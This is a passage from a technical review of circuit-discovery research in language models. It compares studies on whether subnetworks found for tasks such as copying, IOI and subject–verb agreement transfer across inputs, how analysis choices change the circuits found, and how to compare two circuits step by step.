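Their main transfer test starts from the core and adds edges from one group's circuit. In the largest model, this raises accuracy by 75.6 points on that group and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transfers. That share is 81% in the smallest model and at least 93% in the other models. Random edges add only 1–3 points.

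The edges that Makou and colleagues added to the core were probably all the other edges in the circuit, because the gains equal the entire gap between the core and a complete circuit in all five models. The paper describes the added edges as specific to one group, but many of the edges outside the core are common to several groups, which makes the high transfer less surprising. The edges found for only one group seem to matter very little. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone close at least 99% of the gap.

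Circuits still have a small but statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.8 points on their own group. Makou and colleagues attribute it to interchange ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, the added edges raise accuracy by less than half a point under zero ablation, which leaves almost no benefit to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models is about 5 to 7 points, which is larger than under interchange ablation but not statistically significant. There may therefore still be a little real specialisation.

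### Swapping internal states

To test the computation more directly, Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and put it into the model's run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same word group changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

This swap works best late in the network, for example at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then, the residual stream at the last token may already contain the answer, so swapping it would transfer the answer regardless of how the model found it. The test is good evidence that the model represents answers in the same format for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it finds them in the same way. It also uses the full model, so it compares kinds of input rather than directly comparing two circuits.

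Makou and colleagues found one difference in how the model processes rare and common words. The model's top prediction, read off after each layer, settled 78–90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61–72% of the way for common ones. The circuits preserve this delay, and its cause is unknown.

### Would the tests notice two different rules?

A finding of no difference means little unless the tests can detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicates which rule to use. Under one rule, the model must copy a word from the prompt, and under the other it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

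Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not recall, while removing MLP layers did the reverse. This confirmed, before anyone searched for circuits, that the rules used different parts. Circuits for the same rule had an average IoU of 0.789. Circuits for different rules averaged 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Edges from one rule's circuit didn't help with the other rule.

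So the tests can detect a difference when one rule relies on attention and the other on MLP layers. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the tests would detect competing methods that arise naturally in a pretrained model. Such methods might share most of their heads, as the two strategies did in Singh and colleagues' transformer.

A repeat of the main analysis on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are", used another 75 circuits. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit transferred across word groups, though circuits in Pythia-410M still did significantly better on their own group, by 1.9 points. Unlike in the main analysis, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

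Makou and colleagues list further limits. They used one family of models and only three samples per condition. Their masks treat an edge the same way at every token position, so the masks would miss cases where two groups use the same edge at different positions. They claim only that a difference in structure isn't enough to show specialisation, not that all differences between circuits are phantom.

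### Seven analysis choices and 3,218 circuits

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) appears to reach the opposite answer. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would describe a model the same way if they had to document it for a regulator, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The study varied seven choices in the search for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small: the search objective, the ablation, the altered inputs, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompts and the random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and 3,218 of those circuits were distinct.

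The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. A fixed program summarized each circuit in a short statement about which layers perform the computation and how many parts they use. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, was that the computation is spread over many parts in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that a few parts in the late layers perform it. The statements differed for 73% of circuit pairs.

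Mahale argues that these circuits aren't interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models and task | Five Pythia models, copying | GPT-2 small, IOI |
| What varied | Words in the examples | Seven analysis choices |
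| Size of circuits | 2.8–31% of edges on average, depending on the model | 10 to 10,000 edges in the same model |
| Accuracy | At least 80% of the full model's above 70M parameters | 51% to 95%, rising with size |
| Test of what circuits do | Accuracy on other word groups, swapped internal states | Agreement on single sentences |

Differences in size alone can produce very low overlap. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their IoU is 0.1%. A third of Mahale's circuits have 10 edges and 27% have 10,000.

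The low kappa doesn't show that there are different ways of doing IOI either. The smallest circuits are right about half the time, so they aren't doing the task, and their disagreements can't show different ways of doing it. Kappa can also be low for accurate circuits that behave the same on nearly all sentences. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 sentences right, and each makes its five mistakes on sentences the other gets right. They agree on 90 sentences, but we would expect 90.5 by chance given their accuracies, so kappa is slightly below zero and reflects only where the few mistakes fall.

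The two studies therefore answer different questions. Makou and colleagues fixed the method, kept to circuits that mostly work, and found that changing the words hardly changed what the circuits could do. Mahale shows that the choice of method can change what an analyst reports. Even circuits of the same size led to different statements about layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits, so size isn't the only cause. The evaluation metric mattered most, and the random seed, which chose the prompts, made almost no difference.

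One could test whether the two results conflict by comparing Mahale's circuits on new kinds of sentences, using only those that do IOI about as well as GPT-2 and running them all under the same ablation. If they still behaved differently, phantom specialization would be a poor explanation for the difference.

### Different wording, different circuits

Changing the form of the sentence in a prompt has larger effects than changing its words. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variation: circuits change when one draws new examples from the same source, circuits change when one rewords the examples, and a circuit's score varies from one sentence to the next.

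Better scoring reduces the first kind. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's average slope by the total change in the value it carries. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the slope at each step by the change during that step, and add the results. Suppose the value on an edge rises from 0 to 10 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while the slope is 0 in the first step and 2 in the second. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 10 × 1 = 10. Their method gives 0 × 10 + 2 × 0 = 0, which is right if the change on this edge didn't affect the output. With this scoring, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

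The wording of a sentence can change which circuit is found. Wu and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small by finding a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. In one case, they used a circuit found on one sentence to push the model towards a plural verb in another sentence, and the model favoured a singular verb instead.

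They also tested the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues had trained to have few non-zero weights, to see whether this forced the models to reuse one circuit across templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may have been reusing parts for unrelated purposes.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the task can be worded in endless ways. Low overlap between the circuits for different templates doesn't by itself establish that the model uses a different method for each, because Makou and colleagues' circuits also differed and still transferred. To find out, one has to run the circuit for one template on prompts from another.

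### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between variants of a task, using 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One variant might have three names where the other has two, or use letters in place of names. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful to the model on the other variant than that variant's own circuit was, by more than chance would explain.

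| Task | Pairs | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

All nine pairs for the repeated-sequence task transfer both ways. This task is close to the copying task Makou and colleagues used. Copying may therefore be unusually uniform, and their result might not carry over to IOI.

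Overlap is a poor guide to which circuits transfer. The median IoU was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transfer only one way. It was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transfers, which is still higher than the 0.366 between word groups in the largest Pythia model, where transfer was nearly complete. (These circuits keep 5% of the edges and the Pythia ones about 3%, so the comparison is rough.)

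The 86 one-way cases may each involve a single method. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for sums of three numbers also handles sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two doesn't handle sums of three, as one would expect if the longer sum uses the same method with a few extra steps. The seven cases where neither circuit transfers are stronger evidence of different methods. But each circuit contains only the top 5% of edges for its own variant, so even two circuits that share a method could fail to transfer if some of its edges fell just below the cut-off.

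Rai and colleagues also show that a single circuit can mix two methods without any sign of it. They searched for one circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half the box task. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, where 1 matches the full model. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Two runs of a search that weighted the halves of such a dataset differently would find different circuits in the same model.

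### Equal accuracy, different circuit sizes

Circuits can also differ in how many parts they need. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to detect whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All were 100% accurate. For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the running answer, meaning that copying those units' values from one run to another makes the output follow the first run more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

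Language models vary in the same way. On IOI, GPT-2 small needs three attention heads by this test, while five models with the same design but different training seeds need two each. With a 95% threshold, those five models need two or three.

He and colleagues describe such differences as different mechanisms, but a difference in size alone doesn't establish that. If the best pair of heads succeeds 90.1% of the time in one model and 89.9% in another, the first needs two heads to reach 90% and the second needs three or more, though they may work almost identically. In one language model, the size went from two to three and back during the second half of training while accuracy stayed much the same. Two networks could also follow the same steps, with one network spreading a step over more units. These comparisons are also between separately trained networks, so they don't show that one network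 contains circuits of different sizes.

Their results on how many interventions are needed apply directly to subnetworks of one model. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they tried to establish 223 claims of the form "some set of at most $k$ heads is enough", and succeeded for 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set, which took about 1,000 interventions for single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 for pairs. Someone who reports the smallest subnetwork they found has usually shown that it works, but not that every smaller one fails.

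### Comparing methods without naming them

Researchers can sometimes test whether two models use the same method without knowing what the method is. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task. They check whether a model's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The variant should be closer about half the time if both models use the same method, and nearly always if they use different methods.

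In $n$ rounds with two comparisons each, let $s$ be the number of times that the model's own variant is at least as close. The score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

With 100 rounds, models that use the same method should give $s\approx100$ and a score near 1, while models that use different methods should give $s\approx200$ and a score near 0. On the hand-built transformers, models that sort scored 0.01 on average against models that count. Different ways of sorting scored 0.43 against each other, so the score also reflects degrees of similarity. On IOI, GPT-2 models scored 0.13 on average against Pythia models, while scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This fits earlier work that found different IOI circuits in the two families.

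Nobody has tried this on two subnetworks of one model. They would share weights and word embeddings, so their internal vectors could be similar even if they used different methods. Anyone trying it would first need to calibrate the score on a single model with two known rules, such as one of the transformers that Makou and colleagues built for their control.

### Keeping the parts that recur

If single runs are unreliable, researchers can repeat the search and combine the results. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select, using at least three runs, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. This removes edges that one run picked by chance, but it can also remove something the circuit needs. Suppose a circuit needs any one of ten interchangeable edges and each run picks one at random. Three runs pick three different edges 72% of the time, and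 the majority rule then keeps none of them.

Stricter rules for which parts count as recurring make the resulting set less accurate. In the largest Pythia model, for example, the universal core has poor accuracy. A set of recurring parts therefore needs its own accuracy test.

Anani and colleagues' certified circuits formalize the same idea. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, but it covers only small edits to the examples, not changes to the ablation, search method or sentence template.

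Certification also doesn't show that the circuit is the only one. In the toy case, ACDC would keep B in every run, so B would pass although A works just as well. A learned mask would pick A or B at random, so neither edge would pass and the certified circuit would fail. EAP-IG, which Anani and colleagues used for GPT-2, tends to keep both edges, so this problem is less likely there.

The computing time also depends on the search method. Anani and colleagues reuse calculations across their 1,000 runs, so certification takes about 2.4 times as long as a single run. A learned mask has to be trained from scratch for each run. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes on IOI, so 1,000 runs of that length would take about 32 days on one GPU.

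### Reporting a set of subnetworks

When several subnetworks pass the same tests, reporting all of them is more honest than choosing one. It also preserves alternatives that voting would remove, such as the low-overlap sheaves in GPT-2. But the list is useful only if it includes the conditions under which each subnetwork works.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples that give the model's edges similar scores, then finding a circuit for each group. Their method separated IOI from repeated sequences perfectly without task labels, but it was less reliable within a task. Of the seven cases where neither circuit transferred, four showed a clear division, with different circuits covering different variants, compared with two with random splits. In the other cases, the method did not consistently beat random splits.

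Mahale proposes listing every defensible combination of settings in advance and reporting what share of them leads to the most common conclusion. The IOI statement reached 41%, while the most lenient standard in the study requires 80%. With this method, nobody has to agree on the right settings. However, the share depends on which settings are listed, and including settings that produce circuits too small to do the task can lower it. Counting only subnetworks that pass a common accuracy test would be more informative.

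Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates the winner's score. In simulations with 100 prompts, He and colleagues found that taking the result directly from the test led to accepting false claims 38% of the time when the best candidate was actually half a point below the threshold. Analysts should therefore use new examples to retest whatever they decide to report.

### Comparing two subnetworks step by step

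Suppose Edge Pruning, run with different seeds, finds two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, P and Q, each with 800 edges. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

1. **Check that both work.** Fix the ablation, the test sentences and a tolerance of 2 points in advance, and switch on only the selected edges. On 1,000 new sentences from several templates, the full model ranks the right name first in 98% of cases, and P and Q do so in 97%. If one had scored 80%, there would be no point in asking whether it was an equally good alternative.

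2. **Compare the parts.** P and Q share 300 of the 1,300 edges that either contains, an IoU of 23%. Chance would give about 20 shared edges. Ten more runs of the same search give pairs with IoUs between 20% and 30%, so P and Q differ about as much as any two runs.

3. **Compare the outputs.** P and Q each make 30 mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about one and disagree on 58 sentences. They share 20 and disagree on only 20, so they behave alike on familiar sentences. Next, try a new kind of sentence in which each name occurs twice, such as "Mary and John went to the bar. Mary sat down, and John gave a drink to". P gets 50% right and Q gets 95%. With 500 sentences, the standard error is at most 2.2 points, so this is a real difference in output. Check the full model's margins too, in case these sentences are all near ties.

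4. **Test a specific difference in method.** P may simply count names and choose the one that occurs less often, as the three-edge chain in GPT-2 seems to do. Counting doesn't require a head to pick out particular words. So force every attention head in both circuits to give equal weight to all the tokens it can see, and return to the original sentences. P still gets 96% right, while Q falls to 52%. This supports a difference in computation. If both had fallen to 52%, P might just have been a damaged version of Q.

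5. **Find out what the full model uses.** Remove the 500 edges that only P contains from the intact model, then do the same for Q, and compare both with random connected sets of 500 edges. Removing P's edges costs 1 point, about the same as a random set, while removing Q's costs 30. The full model relies on something in Q. P's edges might still be a backup, so remove both sets together as well. If that costs 31 points, there is no sign that P's edges compensate for the loss of Q's. If it costs 45, they probably do.

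6. **Repeat with other choices.** Run steps 3 to 5 again under mean ablation and with several new pairs of seeds. If only P behaves like a name counter, report it as one unusual result. If a third of the runs do, the search regularly finds name counters, and step 5 has to be repeated for each of them before concluding that GPT-2 itself counts names.
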